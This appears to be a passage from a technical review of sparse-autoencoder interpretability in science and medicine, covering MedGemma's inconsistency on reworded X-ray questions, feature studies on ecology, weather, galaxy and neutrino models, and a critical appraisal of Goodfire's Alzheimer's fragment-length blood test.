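The wording of a question can also be a confounder for clinical language models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning in *PSF-Med*. The answer changed for about 3% to 37% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the X-ray collection. For example, the smallest MedGemma model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?"

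To find out why, they compared the features active on the two versions of each question in 158 such contradictions. They used a published dictionary for layer 17 of 34. Its developers trained it on one of Google's general Gemma models, from which MedGemma derives, not on MedGemma itself. The reported fit is still very close, with 0.54% of the variance unexplained.

One feature, number 3818, was often much stronger on formal questions than on casual ones. Its weight was 342 on "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 on "Any evidence of X here?", so it does not simply detect the word "evidence". Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that formal wording makes MedGemma more reluctant to say yes. This cannot explain every case, since in some of their examples a formal rewording changed a no to a yes.

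They then ran the model on the reworded question with the feature's weight restored to its value on the original question. On average, this closed 44.8% of the gap between the two questions in the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The edit reversed only 23 of the 158 contradictions because closing less than half of the gap often isn't enough to change the answer. For example, if the difference in scores is 1 for the original question and −1 for the rewording, closing 45% of the gap raises −1 to −0.1, and the answer is still no.

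A hospital would need a fix that doesn't depend on knowing which questions cause problems, so Sadanandan and Behzadan set the feature to zero on every question and compared this with rewriting each question to fit a fixed template.

| Change | Questions with contradictory answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Another feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
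| Question rewritten to a template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero, and template | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The control in the third row makes this one of the better-supported interventions on a medical model. The effect also appeared on Spanish X-rays, where the contradiction rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. But feature 3818 is not the only cause, since removing any one of the four features with the next largest changes also reduced contradictions by at least 18%.

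The template could probably do much better. Sadanandan and Behzadan's version left 12% of questions unchanged. If it recognised the finding in every question, it would turn all rewordings of a question into the same text, and MedGemma would give the same answer each time because it ran without randomness. For yes-or-no questions, a better template may be a simpler remedy than editing activations, and the SAE is more useful for explaining what goes wrong.

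A model can answer consistently without relying on the X-ray. A larger MedGemma model contradicted itself less often, but 85% of its answers stayed the same when a blank image replaced the X-ray. In the smaller model, setting feature 3818 to zero lowered the share of unchanged answers from 66.4% to 63.1%, so the resulting gain in consistency did not come from ignoring the image.

### What could a doctor do with a feature?

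Metzger and colleagues suggest that doctors could look at the active features behind a language model's recommendation. If the model recommends treatment for heart failure, active features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart would show that it had detected relevant signs. If it recommends an unsafe drug, the features might show whether it had missed an allergy in the patient's notes. Features would need to be named carefully because doctors may interpret the same one differently. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to chest pain, troponin and a change in the heart's electrical trace, which one doctor might call "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend recording such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

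A doctor could also change a concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *Beyond Explanation*, though it uses a concept bottleneck instead of a sparse dictionary. A concept bottleneck is a classifier that scores concepts people chose in advance, then bases its prediction only on those scores. For ovarian ultrasound, they used 34 concepts, including fluid in the abdomen and small projections inside a cyst.

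When a prediction is wrong, the program ranks the concepts by their gradients, sets the top few to 0 or 1, and searches for the smallest change that gives the correct answer. For example, if the classifier wrongly labels a cyst malignant and setting "projections" to 0 corrects it, the doctor can check the image for projections. If there are none, the classifier detected them wrongly; otherwise, it probably gives them too much weight.

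Thapa and colleagues used the corrected scores to retrain the classifier's last step. On ultrasound images unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753 and the AUROC stayed at 0.839. On images more like the training data, accuracy stayed at 0.850, below the 0.890 of the original models without a bottleneck. The gain on chest X-rays was also small, from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. They call a concept "causal" if changing it changes the prediction, so the term describes only the classifier.

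The same procedure would work with a dictionary if the classifier took SAE features as its input, as Witte and colleagues' relapse classifier does. The doctor could then switch off a feature for a scanner or cable that nobody had thought to put on a list of concepts. But a search through thousands of features will often find a change that corrects a given error, so the hospital should test each correction on other patients before keeping it.

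### Tests with doctors

*Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting the features of a tissue-slide model, provides the closest thing to a reader study of SAE features. In a blinded test, two pathologists judged that 82% of the image panels for features showed a single concept. They judged the same of 32 of the 38 features that the tool had rated as mixed. The disagreement arose mostly because the same tissue pattern can occur in several diagnoses. Automatic scores based on diagnostic labels, such as the tool's, can therefore underrate a feature that makes sense to a pathologist.

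This is better evidence about the features than MedGemma's assessment, but none of these studies measured whether doctors make better decisions with SAE features, and none reports a clinical trial. Chapagai and colleagues did test whether saliency maps could reveal a classifier's errors, with poor results.

A useful reader study would show radiologists the same X-rays with the classifier's output alone, with the output and a saliency map, or with the output and named features. It would include many wrong outputs. The features would be worth showing if radiologists rejected more of the wrong outputs with them, without also rejecting more of the correct ones. But a plausible list of findings may make a wrong output more convincing.

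## Uses in ecology, physics and astronomy

Some data from ecology and physics are better than medical scans for testing dictionary learning, because the features are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a feature marks a fish's fin, and a physicist who simulates a particle knows its exact direction.

### From everyday photographs to fish

Before turning to wildlife, Beattie and colleagues tested their method on everyday photographs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on activations from the image model DINOv3, using a general photograph collection. They then looked for features that matched the 151 classes, such as "person" or "toilet", that are labelled in another collection, ADE20K.

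For each class, they kept the single feature that predicted it best and calculated its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.

| Method | Average precision | Classes with a feature at 0.3 or above | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 4 | 0.795 |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 12 | 0.612 |
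| Semi-NMF, which builds activations from non-negative weights | 0.088 | 12 | 0.696 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.224 | 40 | 0.748 |
| Nested (Matryoshka) SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 87 | 0.788 |

The baselines are weaker than they look. The clustering had 16,384 clusters, over 100 for each class, so one cluster could hardly cover most of a common class. There were only 256 principal components to choose from. The comparison omits single neurons and a frozen dictionary, which would be harder to beat. The gap between the two SAEs is more informative because they had the same number of features.

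The team then trained the nested SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish, without any labels for body parts. They tested it on 4,600 other photographs with ten body parts outlined. Seven of the parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean over all ten was 0.543. The clear examples included features for the head, dorsal fin and eye. Parts that covered fewer patches were harder to recover, which fits the earlier finding on artificial data that SAEs miss rare directions. The fish test had no clustering or principal-component baseline.

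### Butterflies that mimic each other

The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved almost identical wing patterns, and biologists tell them apart by small differences. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and tested whether the features could recover these differences for three pairs of look-alike subspecies.

They took each feature's maximum weight in every image and calculated its selectivity:

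*selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|*

An AUROC of 0.95, for example, gives a selectivity of 0.9. The ranking requires knowing which subspecies each image shows, but not which traits matter.

An expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair and matched three to five of them to known traits. The top feature always matched one: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. The expert did not judge low-ranked features, so it is unclear how often a feature would seem to match a trait by chance.

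Biologists already knew all of these traits, but the ranking revealed one *erato* specimen labelled as *melpomene*. Up to two features per pair matched no known trait. These could be new traits, but they could also reflect how the specimens were photographed, so they would need testing on another collection.

### Land cover from satellites

Ecologists also map forests and crops with AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarise a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land as a short list of numbers. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained dictionaries of 1,024 features on these lists, with about 16 features active per square.

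Training improved the fit for AlphaEarth. The trained dictionary explained about 97% of the variance, compared with 78% for an SAE with random, frozen directions and 70% for 16 principal components.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether the features were more specific than the original numbers, but their test mainly measures sparsity. A typical original number was linked to 12 of 20 kinds of land cover, while 88% of the features were linked to one at most, but so were 89% of the frozen SAE's features. A link required an AUROC of at least 0.65, which a feature that is usually zero can reach only by being active on at least 30% of the squares of that kind. The average feature is active on 1.6% of all squares, so most features have no link at all.

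Three hand-picked features seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and northern types. Of the locations where the tropical feature was strongest, 80% had a rainforest climate. However, randomly chosen compact areas of forest matched climate maps about as well, so the features may only mark geographic regions.

Benson and colleagues also used the dictionary to warn when a model of tree height was working on unfamiliar land. In 77 of 88 tests, distances between feature weights predicted the model's errors better than distances between the original AlphaEarth numbers did. A random sparse code helped just as much, and neither method helped for elevation. The researchers consider neither application reliable enough for practical use.

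### Galaxies

In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers answer questions about the shapes of galaxies. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) compared features with these answers for images from the Euclid space telescope. They used Zoobot, a model trained on the volunteers' answers, and a second model trained only to fill in hidden parts of images. For each feature or principal component, they found the strongest rank correlation with any answer. The table gives the averages.

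| Model | Units compared | Top 5 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoobot | Principal components | 0.618 | 0.176 |
| Zoobot | SAE features | 0.402 | 0.296 |
| Image-filling model | Principal components | 0.455 | 0.434 |
| Image-filling model | SAE features | 0.589 | 0.523 |

Random features scored at most 0.04. For Zoobot, an astronomer who wants only the main distinctions would do better with five principal components, but the dictionary is more useful for a longer list of distinctions. Most of the image-filling model's matching answers described image faults such as saturated stars, so its higher scores are less impressive than they seem. Those features could still help astronomers find spoilt images.

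Wu and Walmsley also saw features for things the Galaxy Zoo questionnaire does not cover, such as dust lanes in edge-on galaxies. Astronomers already know about dust lanes, so they are new only relative to the questionnaire.

### Research papers and molecules

In 2024, Wu, Charles O'Neill and others worked on a dictionary for abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. A language model turned each abstract into one list of numbers, and users could strengthen or weaken a feature to steer a literature search. Movva and colleagues' method for proposing hypotheses also starts from lists like these.

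These dictionaries decompose a text model's representations of a collection of documents. A feature for dark matter marks papers that discuss dark matter, so if it predicts citations, the finding is about papers. The feature may suggest an experiment, but it comes from text about the physical system rather than observations of it. A galaxy model's features are more directly tied to the physical system because they come from images of galaxies.

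Chemical language models are an intermediate case, because they read molecules written as text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compared how well probes on SAE features and probes on neurons detected ten common functional groups in 10,000 molecules. The SAE probes had a higher F1 for seven groups, by at most about 0.04. The gain is small, and the groups often appear almost directly in the text, so even an untrained model might do well. Published tests of dictionaries on models of crystals and other materials are hard to find.

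### Storms inside a weather model

DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict the weather from 40 years of reconstructed global conditions. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on GraphCast's middle layer and compared the features with maps of tropical cyclones. The best feature matched the maps with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron.

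MacMillan and Ouellette are too harsh in describing the neuron as little better than random. Points without a storm outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1, so even a good detector can have a low F1. Flagging every point would give an F1 of 0.0002, while a detector that found every storm point and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would get only 0.02. The feature is far more precise than the neuron, but comparing their AUROCs would be fairer.

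The team then changed the feature's weight by up to 50% in either direction at each step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Raising the weight strengthened the predicted storm, and lowering it weakened the storm. A 50% increase made the storm grow without limit, but smaller changes left it on roughly its usual path.

Physics allows a further check that has no close equivalent for a protein model. Around the eye of a hurricane, wind and pressure must approximately satisfy

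*g × slope = v²/r + fv*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the eye, and *f* depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the eye. At 50 km from the eye, with *f* = 0.00007 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a slope of about 5.5 metres per kilometre. If an edit doubles the slope, the wind must rise to about 71 metres per second.

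The edited forecasts kept this balance when the changes were moderate. This makes the forecasts physically plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the feature represents a hurricane as physicists understand one, because GraphCast's later layers may restore the balance after any edit, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette raise. Editing other active features by the same amount would help test this.

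Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The model may have inferred the ice from the weather. But anything that follows the seasons will correlate with sea ice, and features from an untrained GraphCast also had yearly cycles. A better test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features track unusual ice years.

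Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, had less success with Walrus, a general model of fluids. They looked for features that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, in a simulated flow. The best of 22,528 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10% of the features passed the significance threshold, which they set by shuffling the time steps. Enstrophy changes smoothly, so any feature that drifts steadily can correlate with it, and shuffling removes that drift. On maps of the flow, a feature might mark one swirl but not a similar one at the next time step. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not match the features cleanly to standard physical quantities.

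### Neutrinos in the Antarctic ice

The most careful validation in these fields comes from particle physics. The IceCube detector records flashes of light produced when neutrinos collide with the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated IceCube data, summarises each event in an activation of 256 numbers, and a small network uses this to predict the neutrino's direction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on these activations. They split a million events into separate sets for training, measuring the fit, choosing features, checking them and editing them.

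A feature had to pass several tests before they accepted its name:

1. It separated events with and without the property in one set, and again in another.
2. It still did so after the team matched the events on number of pulses, total light, number of reliable pulses and the neutrino's true direction.
3. The team repeated the search with four random seeds to see whether a similar feature appeared.

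The best feature marks bright events with few unreliable pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. A similar feature appeared in all four dictionaries and passed the full tests in three. A feature for events dominated by unreliable pulses passed in only one. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then removed features to see whether the direction network used them. They also trained a second small network to predict the size of the direction error from the same activation.

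| Features removed | Change in direction error | Predicted error multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| 194 features that favour clean events | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| 135 features that favour unreliable pulses | −0.01° | 0.92 |

(The factors apply to the predicted error plus one degree.)

The direction network barely used these features, while the error network relied on them. A feature that seems irrelevant when ablated for one output may therefore matter for another. A feature can also have a large effect without having a clear meaning. Removing one that was loosely related to brightness, but had failed the matching test, raised the direction error by 15° on bright, clean events.

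The team used the error network to keep only the events with low predicted directional error. Without this selection, the median error was 51.3°.

| How the team chose the best 20% of events | Median direction error |
|---|---|
| Most total light | 20.2° |
| Error network | 3.15° |
| Linear regression on the full activation | 3.16° |
| Linear probe for high and low errors | 3.41° |

This is a large practical gain, but it did not come from the SAE features. The error network used the full activation, and a linear regression did equally well. The bright-clean feature was not useful for this selection by itself because it is active on only about 14% of events. The team tried the error network because of what they saw in the dictionary, which also helped to explain the network. Physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call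 the result a positive control.

### What simulation offers

Features in the Geneformer atlas could have failed because the database of gene targets was incomplete. The direction of a simulated neutrino is known exactly, so researchers can measure every error exactly and match events on their true direction. They can also change one cause at a time. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added unreliable pulses to events, and the features responded as expected from their names. With the full simulator, they could rerun the same neutrino with clearer ice or less noise. Biologists can simulate data too, but they have no equations for a whole cell as well tested as those for light and particles.

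The neutrino study used only part of this advantage. It defined its main concepts from detector readings, and the public data do not label events as long tracks or compact bursts, so the team had to estimate each event's shape from the pulses. No feature for event shape passed, although linear probes recovered some of this information. An SAE trained on an early layer had a clear feature for depth in the ice (AUROC 0.986) that was absent from the last layer's dictionary.

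Even complete simulation data do not provide a list of concepts to look for. The equations behind the Walrus flow are known exactly, but physicists still disagree about what counts as a distinct structure in a fluid. A feature may also detect an artifact of the simulator, so its name needs checking on real events. A simulation cannot reveal a new law of nature because it follows equations that physicists wrote, although it may contain consequences of those equations that nobody has noticed. Finding a new law would require a dictionary from a model trained on real observations.

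## From model features to a candidate blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Pleiades is a model trained on DNA from human tissue and blood. Prima Mente, the neuroscience company that developed it, used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but could not tell which signals in the blood the classifier relied on. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), researchers from both companies trace the classifier's predictions to the lengths of DNA fragments. They then build a simple test from those lengths and try it on new people.

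### DNA fragments in blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into short pieces called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins to form nucleosomes, which shield it from these enzymes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 bases wrap around the core of a nucleosome and a linker protein stabilises about 20 more, so the most common fragment in blood is about 167 bases long. Fragment lengths can therefore indicate how a cell packed its DNA and how it died. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, which tend to release shorter fragments.

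Cell-free DNA also keeps its methylation, the chemical tags on some bases that help control genes. These tags differ between cell types, so they can show which kind of cell a fragment came from. Earlier work on Alzheimer's disease had focused on methylation, and the team expected it to be the main signal.

Pleiades has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a base or a methyl group. For the Alzheimer's classifier, Prima Mente used only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. The classifier combines Pleiades's activations for the fragments in each region, then combines the results from all regions into one summary per person.

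The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The independent test set had 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, in how doctors diagnosed the disease, and possibly in how laboratories handled the samples.

### From nine features to eleven measurements

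The team first trained probes on the last layer's activations for single fragments. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but predicted its position in the genome less well. The classifier could therefore have used methylation, length or both.

To find out which it used, the team trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and applied gradient-based feature attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. They responded to length in different ways, which looks like feature splitting.

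The team then studied how Pleiades represents length. When they reduced the activations to three principal components, the points lay along a smooth U-shaped curve ordered by length. They measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, reasoning that the model may represent some lengths more precisely than others. The write-up is inconsistent about 167 bases, reporting a minimum in curvature there in the results section but peaks at 147 and 167 in the discussion. The simple test does not depend much on this, because biologists already knew both lengths were important.

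For the test, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions. The measures included the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidates.

The researchers then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose the mean lengths in three regions are 168, 165 and 160 bases. If a laboratory's procedure shortens every fragment by five bases, the means change but their order does not. Ranking therefore removes any difference between laboratories that affects all regions equally.

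To choose among the candidates, the team drew 100 bootstrap samples. Each was the same size as the training group and drawn at random from it, with some people appearing more than once and more than a third not appearing. The team kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90 samples and built the test as a logistic regression on them. These candidates came from regions linked to both nerve and immune cells. Among them, the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core appeared more often than expected.

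Goodfire calls this step distillation. The term usually means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, but this regression was trained on the diagnoses. According to *BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, the full Pleiades classifier had an AUROC of about 0.82, close to the regression's. But similar scores do not show that the two rely on the same signal. Comparing their predictions person by person would be a better check.

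### Results on 25 people

The team repeated the selection with measures of methylation and estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type (cell-type deconvolution). All rows except the last are for the 25 people from OPTIMA.

| Measures in the regression | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
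| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and deconvolution | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The interval for length excludes 0.5, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Length's advantage over methylation is much less certain. The difference is 0.23, and if the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be about 0.16, so the true difference could be zero. Both scores come from the same people, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Goodfire does not report one.

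There is even less evidence that the combined test is better than length alone. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, the AUROC would be calculated from 156 patient-control pairs (12 × 13). Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08, more than the 0.06 gained by adding the other measures. The team also compared six sets of measures on these 25 people, so the best of the six scores is probably a little too high. With 400 people, the interval for length would be about a quarter as wide, roughly 0.73 to 0.83.

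The bootstrap selection protects less against chance findings than it seems to. If none of the 2,478 candidates had any link with Alzheimer's disease, about 12 would still separate patients from controls at the 1-in-200 significance level by chance. Many of these could survive repeated resampling, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same people. Shuffling the diagnoses and repeating the whole selection would show how many candidates pass by chance. Without that check, the independent test set is the main evidence that the 11 measures can distinguish patients from controls.

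The Parkinson's score of 0.51 also has more than one possible explanation. Goodfire takes it as a sign that the test is specific to Alzheimer's disease and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But the test may have failed because the laboratory prepared the Parkinson's samples differently. Including samples from some Alzheimer's patients in the same batch would help to rule this out. To show that the test can tell the diseases apart, researchers would need to compare Alzheimer's patients directly with Parkinson's patients.

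### Disease or sample handling?

Several factors before sequencing affect fragment length. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), lists the type of collection tube, the delay before processing, storage and the method of preparing DNA for sequencing. Eating also affects fragment length. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and fell below its starting level after two hours.

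Suppose patients gave blood at a busy clinic and controls gave it at a research centre that processed it immediately. In a common type of tube, white blood cells release DNA into the sample when processing is delayed. Ranking the regions might not remove this effect, because the added DNA may change some regions more than others, and several of the 11 measures come from regions linked to immune cells.

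Testing on OPTIMA makes an artefact somewhat less likely, because a quirk of the training samples might not recur in a separate cohort. But OPTIMA is also an Oxford University project, so the two cohorts may share some procedures. An artefact could appear in both if patients differed from controls in the same way. The team acknowledges that fragment length may track confounders instead of the disease, and that it has not done the experiments needed to establish a mechanism.

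Outside evidence on fragment length in Alzheimer's disease is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study from 2020 in which patients had less DNA than healthy older people in the peaks at about 166 and 500 bases. The general idea therefore predates Goodfire's work, although Goodfire is right that nobody had explored it systematically. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025), median fragment length did not differ significantly between 35 patients (167 bases) and 35 controls (165 bases). Neither study tests Goodfire's claim directly, because Goodfire's ranked measures ignore overall length and compare regions within a person.

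The link between Alzheimer's disease and length differences between regions has therefore been tested on independent data, though only barely. The stabilising residues in nanobodies are less well tested, since only a simulation supports them.

### What did the dictionary add?

The probes had shown that Pleiades represents length, and combining the SAE with attribution gave evidence that the classifier relies on it. That evidence is about the model, and only the regression on new people links length to the disease.

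The evidence about the model is also incomplete. The research post gives no ablation result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for potential customers, says the team ablated the main signals but doesn't give the results. Goodfire reports no results from a random dictionary, an untrained copy of Pleiades or a second random seed. A feature that correlates with fragment length may also carry other information. According to Liu and colleagues, fragments with little methylation are generally shorter, so some of the nine features could partly represent methylation.

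A simpler analysis without an SAE might have led to the same conclusion. The length of every fragment is known exactly, so the team could have measured how the classifier's output changes along the direction of the length probe, as TCAV does. They could also have shortened the input fragments and rerun the classifier. Both experiments test the effect of length directly.

A laboratory might have found the same pattern without Pleiades by applying ordinary statistics to fragment length, methylation and cell-type measures from the same 81 people. Fragment length was already an established marker in cancer research, and the final test uses only measures calculated from the raw fragments.

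Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning the model helped the team decide which of many possible signals to test first. The description is fair, because the team had expected methylation to dominate and changed its priorities because of what it saw. But triage is most valuable when each hypothesis needs an expensive experiment, and calculating another set of length measures takes little effort. The dictionary would have been harder to replace if the nine features had tracked something nobody had thought to train a probe for.

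### Since January 2026

Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente is a customer, so both companies benefit if the result looks important. The research post calls the work an "early proof-of-concept", but Goodfire's marketing page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The marketing page also says the team validated the test on an independent cohort, but doesn't mention that this cohort had 25 people.

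In January, Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and it promises a publication on its customer page. As of October 2026, results from those cohorts and replications by other groups are hard to find. A paper on the model itself, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, appeared at ICML in 2026. Its abstract mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's disease, so the paper's acceptance is little evidence for the blood test. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, which could provide a larger test.

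Any new test will also have to compete with existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's disease by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). One of them, PrecivityAD2, measures amyloid and tau proteins. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that it detects amyloid plaques in the brain with over 90% accuracy, though WashU researchers invented the underlying technology. This figure can't be compared with Goodfire's AUROC, because the Oxford patients had a clinical diagnosis, while PrecivityAD2 detects plaques.

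A length test could still be useful if it added information to the protein tests. GEN reports a "success rate" of 89% for Pleiades in early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when it is combined with protein markers. These figures are for the full model, not the 11 length measures. GEN does not report the rate for the proteins alone, so we can't judge from these figures what Pleiades contributed.

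### Steps another team could reuse

Other teams could use the same sequence to turn a feature into a tested hypothesis, with a check at each step:

1. Set aside people from another site before looking at any feature. Nobody should use their data for the attribution, the choice of measures or the choice between models.
2. Train probes for every relevant property that can be measured directly. Each probe should do clearly better than the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.
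3. Train a dictionary and rank its features by attribution. Ablating the top features should reduce the classifier's AUROC more than ablating other, equally active ones, and dictionaries trained with other seeds should point to the same property.
4. Translate the features into a quantity that can be calculated from the raw data. Changing this quantity in the input, while keeping related ones fixed, should change both the features and the prediction. For Pleiades, this means comparing fragments that differ in length but have similar methylation.
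5. Fit a simple classifier to the new quantity. It should do better than one based on age, sex and records of sample handling. If the team shuffles the diagnoses and repeats the whole selection, few measures should survive. A direct search of other plausible measures, made with equal effort, shows whether the dictionary was needed.
6. Fix every setting and run the classifier once on the people set aside. There should be enough of them, probably several hundred, for a narrow interval. The classifier should also improve on the best existing test when doctors use the two together.
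7. Test the explanation in a laboratory. Splitting each blood sample and processing the parts after different delays should barely change the score. If the proposed cause is damage to nerve cells, damaging such cells in a dish should release shorter fragments from the regions that the classifier uses.
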